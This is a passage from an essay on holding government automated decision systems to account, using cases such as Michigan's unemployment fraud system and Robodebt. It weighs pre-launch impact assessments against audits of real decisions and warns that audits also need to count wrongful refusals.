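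The remedies can be weak or late. Michigan's unemployment agency agreed in a 2017 settlement not to use its fraud system's automatic functions without human review, but many findings its investigators had handled were also wrong. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people can sue for damages when state agencies violate their constitutional rights. The ruling may make other agencies more careful, but it came seven years after the automatic decisions ended.

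### Protection or paperwork?

Critics of binding duties say that officials will complete the forms and learn nothing, and there is good evidence that this happens. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on many kinds of assessment, found that officials often do assessments minimally and that the assessments are not achieving their aims. In several European countries, officials tended to start assessing a regulation late in the policy process.

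Procedures also cause delay. If an agency spends an extra year assessing a calculator that makes fewer mistakes than its officials, claimants suffer another year of the officials' mistakes. Caputo describes an American air-quality rule that took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. He argues that each new layer of procedure makes individual decisions easier to review but the government as a whole harder to understand.

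Public bodies could spend less time on assessments by sharing the work. After a Dutch pilot of human-rights assessments for algorithms, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended coordinating them better between public bodies, especially where municipalities use the same algorithm. Suppose 300 municipalities each spend 80 hours assessing the same program, or 24,000 hours in all. If one of them did the full assessment and the others spent eight hours each on local differences, the total would be about 2,500 hours. Staff who review ten cases a day could check about 27,000 individual decisions in the time saved. However, a mistake in the shared assessment would affect all 300 municipalities.

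The argument for binding duties is that the agencies that most need checking may be the least willing to check themselves. A department that counts Robodebt's false debts as savings will not volunteer to find out how many are false. Outsiders can't easily check instead, because they may not know that a system exists. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards report at least 55 automated systems in British government, a count taken from a charity's register.

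The paperwork objection is much stronger against impact assessments than against audits of real decisions. An official can write an assessment without opening a case file, and if she writes it before launch, it can't include faults that appear later. Someone has to open the files to report the result of a random audit honestly. The audit also produces an error rate that an outside auditor can check by re-examining some of the same cases. Green's institutional oversight requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. It would be a stronger safeguard if the agency also had to publish that error rate every year afterwards.

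Even a duty to audit needs someone outside the agency to enforce it. The federal government re-checks states' food-stamp audits and can impose penalties, but these are mainly for wrong payments. A law that requires audits must also count wrongful refusals, or agencies will have a reason to reduce wrong payments by wrongly refusing more people.
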